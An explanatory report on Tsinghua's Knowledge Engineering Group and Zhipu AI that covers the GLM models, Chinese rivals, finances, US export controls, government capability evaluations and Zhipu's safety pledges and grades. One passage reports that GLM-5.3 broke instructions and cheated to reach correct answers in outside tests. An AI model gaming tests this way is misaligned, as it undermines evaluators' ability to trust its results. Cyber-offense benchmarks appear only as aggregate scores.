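# Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group and Zhipu AI in China's Frontier AI Race and Safety Debate

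## What are KEG and Zhipu, and who are their Chinese rivals?

The Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) is a research lab in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Knowledge engineering is the branch of artificial intelligence that puts facts into a form computers can search and reason over. In 2019, researchers from the lab founded Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, one of China's best-known families of large language models. Outside China, the company calls itself Z.ai. Its main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team.

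### The lab and the company

In a statement translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Zhipu wrote that it "evolved from technological achievements at Tsinghua University". The Beijing government credited KEG's research in particular in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Smartkarma's investor profile, *Knowledge Atlas Technology (2513 HK)*, gives Zhipu's founding year as 2019. Knowledge Atlas Technology is the English name under which Zhipu first sold shares.

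Several people still have ties to both Tsinghua and Zhipu. The GLM-5 Team's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), carries the byline "Zhipu AI & Tsinghua University" and lists six advisers: Tang Jie, Yuxiao Dong, Juanzi Li, Hongning Wang, Minlie Huang and Bin Xu. Tang is the professor most closely associated with KEG. He is also Zhipu's founder, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, a report by 吕 (2026) for the business outlet Yicai, and he previews new models on social media. Li is a non-executive director of the company. Tang is not among the nine directors named in the July 2026 stock exchange filing by Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026), so any influence he has over the company does not come from a seat on its board.

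The GLM-5 paper's byline gives no individual affiliations, so a reader cannot tell from it who worked for Tsinghua and who worked for Zhipu. It is fair to call the research behind GLM joint work, but Zhipu is responsible for the products. It runs the services, sets the prices, decides when to publish a model and answers to shareholders for all of it. Tsinghua also houses AI governance institutes that are not part of Zhipu.

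### What kind of models these are

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Zhipu released GLM-5 this way under the permissive MIT licence, according to its *GLM-5* model card. A developer can instead keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's computers, and Zhipu takes both approaches.

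GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them on each token (a word or word fragment). It can do this because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of them. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but the computation per token is roughly a twentieth of what it would be if every parameter were used.

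Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text and code, which for GLM-5 contained 28.5 trillion tokens. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. The GLM-5 Team first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The first round covered mathematics, science and code. The second covered agentic work, meaning long tasks that the model carries out with tools, and used more than 10,000 environments built from real software projects. The third covered general quality, including factual accuracy and tone. Because each round can erode what an earlier one taught, the team finally trained the model to imitate saved copies of itself from the previous stages.

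### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4

GLM-4.5, released in 2025, had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. GLM-5 doubled the total, and according to SemiAnalysis, its weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 11 February 2026. GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, was GLM-5 with further post-training. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it could work on a single coding task for up to eight hours. GLM-5.2 followed in June with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, up from about 200,000 in GLM-5.

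On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights. The company kept the existing base model. 吕 puts GLM-5.3's size at 753 billion parameters, about the same as its predecessor, and reports that Zhipu attributed the whole improvement to post-training, with longer runs, more varied task environments and more reinforcement learning. Zhipu argued that the existing base model was still far from its limit. This argument also suited Zhipu, because its rival Moonshot had just released a model almost four times as large.

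GLM-5.4, launched on 23 November, is Zhipu's first flagship built as a "Loop Transformer", according to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). An ordinary model passes each token once through a stack of distinct layers. A looped model runs a group of layers several times with the same weights, which adds depth without adding parameters. This saves memory, but every extra pass still takes computing time. Zhipu estimates that GLM-5.4 is on a level with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, while 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) gives its actual count as 700-odd billion. When subscribers first got the model, Zhipu had published neither a parameter count nor benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu did acknowledge that the model slips easily into very long bouts of reasoning, which the company says improve its results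 on long tasks.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 first to subscribers of its coding service. It opened API access on 2 December at the previous model's price, as IT之家 reported in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The company also plans to release the weights "responsibly" but has not set a date.

Zhipu's management expects to launch GLM-5.5, a much bigger model with about 3 trillion parameters, in December, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*. It had apparently not come out by 5 December, when GLM-5.4 was still the newest model Zhipu had on sale. The launch may already have been delayed once. In October, 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026) relayed notes of uncertain origin, circulating online, that gave the launch date as the end of October or the start of November.

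### The rivals

DeepSeek is the best known abroad of Zhipu's Chinese rivals. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer created it in 2023 and paid for its early models, so DeepSeek, unlike Zhipu, did not need to seek investors. It became known for its open-weight models. Its large model in the second half of 2026 was V4-Pro, and in October it added a lighter one, V4.1 Flash.

Moonshot AI, also founded in 2023, is a venture-backed start-up that makes the Kimi models. It too has published weights for its main releases. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in October 快科技 still considered it the largest open model from any developer. By late November Moonshot had moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the 3-trillion-parameter class, as 东方财富网 noted in *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026).

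Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its e-commerce and cloud businesses. It has released the weights of many Qwen models but keeps some of its strongest ones behind an API. In November TechNode reported that Alibaba was training the next generation of Qwen on chips it had designed itself, an option Zhipu does not have. Alibaba is one of Zhipu's largest competitors, but according to TechCentral it also owns shares in Zhipu, as does Tencent.

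Zhipu's other rivals include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and MiniMax, which, like Zhipu, trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. ByteDance released Doubao 2.1 Pro in June, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股智谱涨幅扩大至13%，总市值重回1万亿港元* (2026), and MiniMax released M3.1 Flash in October.

These companies no longer compete mainly by being cheap. 吕 reports that in August DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's peak-hour price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. GLM-5.2 cost 28 yuan and Kimi K3 cost 100.

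They also borrow from one another, which open publication makes easy. GLM-5, for example, uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's version adds a small, low-compute indexer that scores the earlier tokens, and the model then runs the full comparison only on those with the highest scores. GLM-5 selects 2,048 of them.

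The GLM-5 Team estimates that this method cuts the attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The main stage of adapting an existing model to it took 20 billion tokens of training, compared with the 944 billion DeepSeek used for its own conversion. The team calls the method lossless, but in its own comparison of base models, scores rose on two of four long-text tests, tied on one and fell by about three points on the last.

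The GLM-5 team also borrows from American work. It chose mathematics and science problems of the right difficulty by keeping those that its previous model usually failed but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. It also credits Anthropic's Claude as the precedent for two of the ways GLM-5 handles its reasoning between steps. Such borrowing makes it hard for a Chinese lab to keep a lead in architecture for long, and money, computing power and the quality of post-training probably matter more.

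### Money

Investors valued Zhipu at close to $3 billion in 2024, according to TechCentral. The company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and the Knowledge Atlas Technology prospectus implies net proceeds of about HK$4.2 billion. Six months later, it sought another HK$31.4 billion through a share placement, according to Cao (2026) in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. It has also proposed a second listing in mainland China.

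Zhipu's business is small, with 2025 revenue of about 724 million yuan ($105 million), according to Stockopedia's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Share News*. Its shareholders' funds, which are assets minus liabilities, fell from minus 4.0 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to minus 8.1 billion a year later, according to etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial data service. That fall is more than five times the year's revenue. Share issues and revaluations also affect the figure, so it doesn't equal the annual loss, but it leaves little doubt that Zhipu was spending several times what it earned. By June 2026, after its listing, shareholders' funds were plus 4.4 billion yuan.

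None of this deterred investors. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). That is around 1,200 times its revenue for the previous year.

Zhipu was probably worth much less at the start of December, though only a rough estimate is possible. Its filing of 4 December, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists a total of 487.6 million shares, and 20.1 billion yuan of bonds that holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50 each. At that price the company would be worth about HK$435 billion. Issuers normally set such a price above the market price, so the shares were most likely trading for less when Zhipu sold the bonds. The share price also swings a good deal, and rose 8.5 percent on the morning of 1 December, according to 每日经济新闻 in *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026).

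### US restrictions and the question of chips

Zhipu can't openly buy American chips that are under US export controls unless the seller gets a licence. On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the company and nine related firms to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. The rule (Federal Register, 2025) covers every item subject to US export regulations, and officials are presumed to refuse a licence. Commerce said the firms "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research. The law requires the government to have specific facts behind a listing, but the published rule does not set them out or describe any military project or customer.

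Zhipu replied that it "strongly opposes" the decision, which it said had no factual basis, Cash (2025) reported in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. It also told investors not to worry, and Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, quoted the company as saying it had all the core technology it needed. Its releases since then partly support that claim, but in November 2026 快科技 described Chinese developers as short of both computing power and funding. It is hard to say how much of Zhipu's share of that shortage comes from the Entity List, because separate US rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China as a whole.

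This is why it matters which chips trained GLM-5. The GLM-5 paper does not support the popular claim, made by TechBriefly among others, that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, without any hardware from Nvidia, the dominant American supplier. If the claim were true, export controls would have failed to keep a Chinese lab from training a near-frontier model. The paper's chapter on Chinese hardware is about running the finished model, which works on chips from seven domestic makers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. In its worked example, engineers compress GLM-5 to run on a single Huawei Ascend machine by storing the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers.

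The GLM-5 Team names no chip maker when describing its pre-training infrastructure. Elsewhere in the paper, it reports that CUDA versions of a sorting operation wrecked reinforcement learning within a few steps. CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, so Nvidia hardware probably had some part in the experiments, whatever the main run used. GLM-5 runs on Huawei's chips, but it remains unconfirmed whether Zhipu trained it on them.

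## How close is Zhipu to its Chinese rivals and to the leading US labs?

In the summer of 2026 Zhipu was about half a year behind the leading US labs overall, and probably a little closer in cybersecurity. It was at or near the top among Chinese developers, though the ranking changed almost monthly. Most of the independent evidence comes from two government bodies that evaluate AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their most detailed studies cover GLM-5.2, with less evidence available on GLM-5.3 and very little on GLM-5.4.

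### How evaluators estimate a lag in months

A model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earlier leading model whose results it matches. To find the match, an evaluator has to combine many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) of different difficulty into one number. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does this with item response theory, which came out of human exam testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

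p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It then draws the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for two models D points apart,

odds ratio = 10^(D/400).

Two models of very different ability can get similar scores on an easy test. If a model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, its odds of solving one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves 10 in every 11, or about 91 percent. On easier tasks, where the weaker model solves 90 percent, the stronger one solves about 99 percent.

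The same lag in months can represent different gaps in ability. When US labs are improving fast, a four-month lag can be a wider gap than a six-month lag was a year earlier. The formula also gives each model a single ability score, which describes a model poorly if its developer trained it unusually hard in one field. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

### GLM-5.2 and the dispute over Zhipu's claims

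CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, and its parent agency NIST (2026) published it on 17 July.

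The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems, public) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
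| CTF-Archive Diamond (security puzzles, public) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA, well within the margin of error. It scored 19 points lower on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not published. If each benchmark behaved like a single task, the PortBench gap would put GLM-5.2 about 130 points behind on CAISI's scale, and the GPQA gap would put it about 10 points ahead.

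Zhipu had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar numbers of tokens. An early press report, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), went further and put the model's agentic capabilities on a par with those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at roughly half the running cost. CAISI disagreed about coding, writing that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

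There is no sign that Zhipu made up its scores. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced Zhipu's published results on GPQA and a mathematics exam. The disagreement is more about which tests to trust. Tasks from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune a model towards the kinds of task that public benchmarks contain. Neither can easily happen with a test that nobody outside CAISI has seen. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public.

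Scores also depend on the test set-up. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Zhipu supplied. PortBench covers only one specialized kind of programming, and outsiders can't check it. But a 19-point gap is about three times the combined standard error, so CAISI's reading is more convincing than Zhipu's.

### UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks

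UK AISI reached a similar result with different tests. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The first of the study's two parts consisted of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

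The second part used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Zhipu's model was therefore further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, although UK AISI gives this part less weight because it used only a few ranges. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks security knowledge or loses track during a long task.

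UK AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than a well-protected real network. UK AISI also warns against extending the result to other abilities or later models. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the models that came before them.

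Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is cheaper to use than Opus but much more expensive than DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the prices advertised in July, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A customer who cared mainly about cost therefore had little reason to choose Zhipu.

### The changing order among Chinese labs

In February, GLM-5 scored higher than DeepSeek V3.2 and about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the GLM-5 Team's own tests. DeepSeek then moved ahead with V4 Pro. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April and considered it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 overtook V4 Pro in June, with its clearest advantage on cyber tasks, but most of the differences in CAISI's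 table are a point or two, and V4 Pro scored slightly higher on PortBench.

Zhipu kept the lead for a month. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most cyber-capable US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 also scored 32 percent to GLM-5.2's 24 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 tasks that measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome in that test, which the leading models reached on 20 tasks on average. The two institutes ran only a few tests, so the size of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain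 than the lead itself.

GLM-5.3 put Zhipu back in the lead on many tests in August. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 also has comparable figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which neither government study covered. The DeepSeek column is for the 13 August version of V4 Pro.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.2 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
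| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.9 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 73.0 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 62.5 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 56.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, rating) | 1769 | 1682 | 1590 | 1739 | 1743 | 1730 |

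By these figures Zhipu and Moonshot were about level in coding, and Moonshot was better at using tools. Qwen was well behind both on DeepSWE, but on professional work it was second only to GLM-5.3 among the Chinese models and almost level with Fable 5. Zhipu chose the tests and ran many of them itself, so the small differences mean little. Both companies have since released newer models, so the order in the table, which dates from August, may well have changed by December.

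### GLM-5.3 and the US frontier

The most widely reported figure for GLM-5.3 was 84.5 percent on CyberGym. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the model narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 83.8. Zhipu's model card lists the 83.8 under Fable 5 "with fallback", which presumably means another model answered when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also names Fable 5, so Fable 5 is probably the right comparison.

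Either way, the 0.7-point lead is too small to matter. It amounts to about ten of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. Zhipu reported a single run, and chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points.

The US lead is much clearer when a model has to exploit a flaw as well as find it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent in Zhipu's tests, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4, while the best US model scored 78.0. On ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours and the best US model solved 293. Zhipu's rules for this test also favoured GLM-5.3 over its Chinese rivals. In applying the time limit, Zhipu took account of how fast each model usually produces text, which is 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could do almost three times as much reasoning as Kimi K3 before time ran out.

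Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the jump from GLM-5.2 in its own tests, published on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier assessment, from 17 September, in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

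Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, go further and compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. They describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic's closed models compete with Zhipu's, so it has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous. Still, CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, only three points above Zhipu's figure for GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough, because Zhipu's scoring gave GLM-5.2 three points more than CAISI's did. On this one test, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind Mythos Preview.

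A broader measure, a cyber index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on this index, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is no shorter than UK AISI's range for GLM-5.2, so Zhipu's rapid progress over the summer seems to have done little to narrow its gap with the US labs.

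Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This standard is lenient because a model can meet it and still fail most of the time.

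Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that in separate tests GLM-5.3 also broke instructions and cheated to get correct answers. This affects how far one can trust its other scores. For CyberGym, Zhipu blocked most internet access and removed the software's version history, where a model might look up the answer. For two other benchmarks, Zhipu said the original checks against cheating were rejecting valid solutions, and replaced them with inspection by a language model. That may be reasonable, but it means Zhipu is responsible for checking whether its own model cheated.

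Results from outside testers are therefore better evidence. The evaluator Proximal tested GLM-5.3 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, and that GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Fable 5 had a "dominance" score of 88 percent and GLM-5.3 had 78 percent. This is stronger evidence for Zhipu's claim to be close to the frontier in coding than anything the company published about GLM-5.2.

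### Do coding and cyber scores reflect general ability?

There is good reason to doubt that GLM-5.3's performance on cyber tasks reflects its overall capability. Zhipu specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. A model can improve a great deal at tasks it has practised and hardly at all at others. GLM-5.2's results support this doubt, since it lagged by four months on cyber tasks and six months overall.

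Even CAISI's overall scale depends heavily on these two fields. Four of its 15 benchmarks test cybersecurity and three test software. The other eight cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, but the leading models now get nearly everything right on several of them. For example, every model in CAISI's table scored at least 95 percent on the three mathematics tests. Such tests barely distinguish strong models, so coding and cyber tasks account for much of the measured gap.

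Still, GLM-5.3's results on broader tests suggest that its improvement was fairly general. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, it scored 62.5 percent with tools, up from GLM-5.2's 54.7 and a point or two below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval-AA, where the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis rates models on professional work, GLM-5.3 scored 1769, up from GLM-5.2's 1508 and above both US models. If these ratings follow the standard Elo formula from chess, which has the same form as CAISI's, evaluators would prefer GLM-5.3's work to GLM-5.2's about 82 percent of the time and to Fable 5's about 54 percent.

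Artificial Analysis also gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on its general index on 18 August, level with Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. So the objection is right about lags based on cyber tests alone, which probably understate Zhipu's lag by a month or two. It doesn't change the broader picture that Zhipu is near the top in China and within a year of the US frontier.

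### GLM-5.4

There is hardly any data for comparing Zhipu's newest model with others. Two days after the launch, 송 (2026) reported in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that Zhipu had released no benchmark scores for the full model and that no independent evaluation existed. Zhipu's figures came from a test model with 30 billion parameters, which it built with and without the looped design. The looped version used about 10 percent more training computation. It scored 30.4 on a mathematics exam, compared with 19.2 for the version without the looped design, and 56.3 compared with 47.6 on GPQA, but gained only about three points on tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

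These results suggest that the design works, at least at small scale. They can't support Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.4 equals much larger models, because gains in a small model may shrink in one 25 times the size.

Informal trials of GLM-5.4 use only a handful of tasks judged by taste, so they are weak evidence of how far it is from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The software developer Willison (2026) asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and in *GLM-5.4* found the model's attempt similar in quality to GLM-5.3's. On 1 December, the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) compared GLM-5.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra on creative coding. In *实测GLM-5.4*, its reviewers preferred GLM-5.4's night-time city scene, game controls and video animation. The last broad comparison with US models is still the one from August, and OpenAI has since gone from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra.

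## What has Zhipu promised and done on safety?

Zhipu made its main safety promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. It agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would not accept and what it would do if a model came close to them. Two years later it had not published one. Since August 2026, however, it has held back the weights of its strongest models for extra safety testing.

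### The Seoul Commitments

The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, listed Zhipu among the sixteen companies that agreed to the commitments on 21 May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company in this first group. Two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined later.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* summarised the steps in the commitments. A company assesses a model's risks at every stage from design to use. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unacceptable and explains how it will keep its models below them. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it must not develop or deploy the model.

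Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise one that ignores them, so publishing the thresholds is the most important part of the pledge. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether GLM-5.3 crossed a cybersecurity threshold without knowing whether the company set one and, if so, where.

The signatories promised to publish their frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, reported that Zhipu still had not published a framework on 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. It also found no framework from Mistral, a French company that signed on the same day as Zhipu. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one.

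There is no sign that Zhipu has caught up since. Press reports on GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 mention safety assessments but no thresholds. DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that it had been described as the first in China written specifically for open-weight releases. Zhipu may have an internal policy, but that would not meet the pledge.

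A published framework doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model came near their limits. But people could notice these changes only because the companies had put the original promises in writing.

### Zhipu's grades in the AI Safety Index

The institute grades leading AI companies about every six months. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

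Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, Zhipu fifth, and Mistral last with 0.33. The table compares Zhipu's grades with those of three other companies and with its own grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

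| Domain | Zhipu, winter 2025 | Zhipu, summer 2026 | Alibaba, summer 2026 | DeepSeek, summer 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | D | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | C- | D | D | D- | B+ |
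| Overall | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

Zhipu's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is too small to matter. Alibaba got the same letter grade as Zhipu in five domains and a better one in governance. Zhipu's lead over DeepSeek is more solid, since Zhipu did better in three domains and no worse in the others, but these grades came out before DeepSeek's December policy.

Zhipu's grades fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, but its grade for current harms, which depends heavily on safety benchmarks, rose. The institute had added two indicators and one panel member since the winter, and xAI and DeepSeek fell about twice as far as Zhipu. Some of Zhipu's drop may therefore come from stricter marking.

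The reviewers considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. They gave it some credit for its dedicated safety team, the safety research built into its products, and how it handles incidents and the risks of using its own models internally. But they found no clear governance structure and no policy to protect whistleblowers.

The panel's harshest criticism concerned existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Zhipu left this to government guidance, which the panel called "complete passivity". The institute criticised Alibaba and DeepSeek in the same words, so the criticism was not specific to Zhipu.

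Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The 35 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Companies seldom publish details of their internal precautions, so Zhipu's credit for them probably rests partly on its survey answers, which the institute cannot check. Replying to the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so it makes Zhipu look somewhat more open than Alibaba and DeepSeek regardless of what its answers were.

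### Are the grades fair to a Chinese company?

Some of the indicators suit Western companies better. Two of the ten for information sharing concern a G7 reporting scheme and an EU code of practice, and China belongs to neither group. Chinese regulation relies more on legal duties than on voluntary policies. Developers must file their algorithms with the authorities, carry out security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan (about 7 percent of Zhipu's 2025 revenue) or 5 percent of turnover. These rules give companies less reason to write their own policies, and the institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese companies have made so few voluntary commitments.

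The institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. If anything, the rules helped Zhipu. The institute wrote that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

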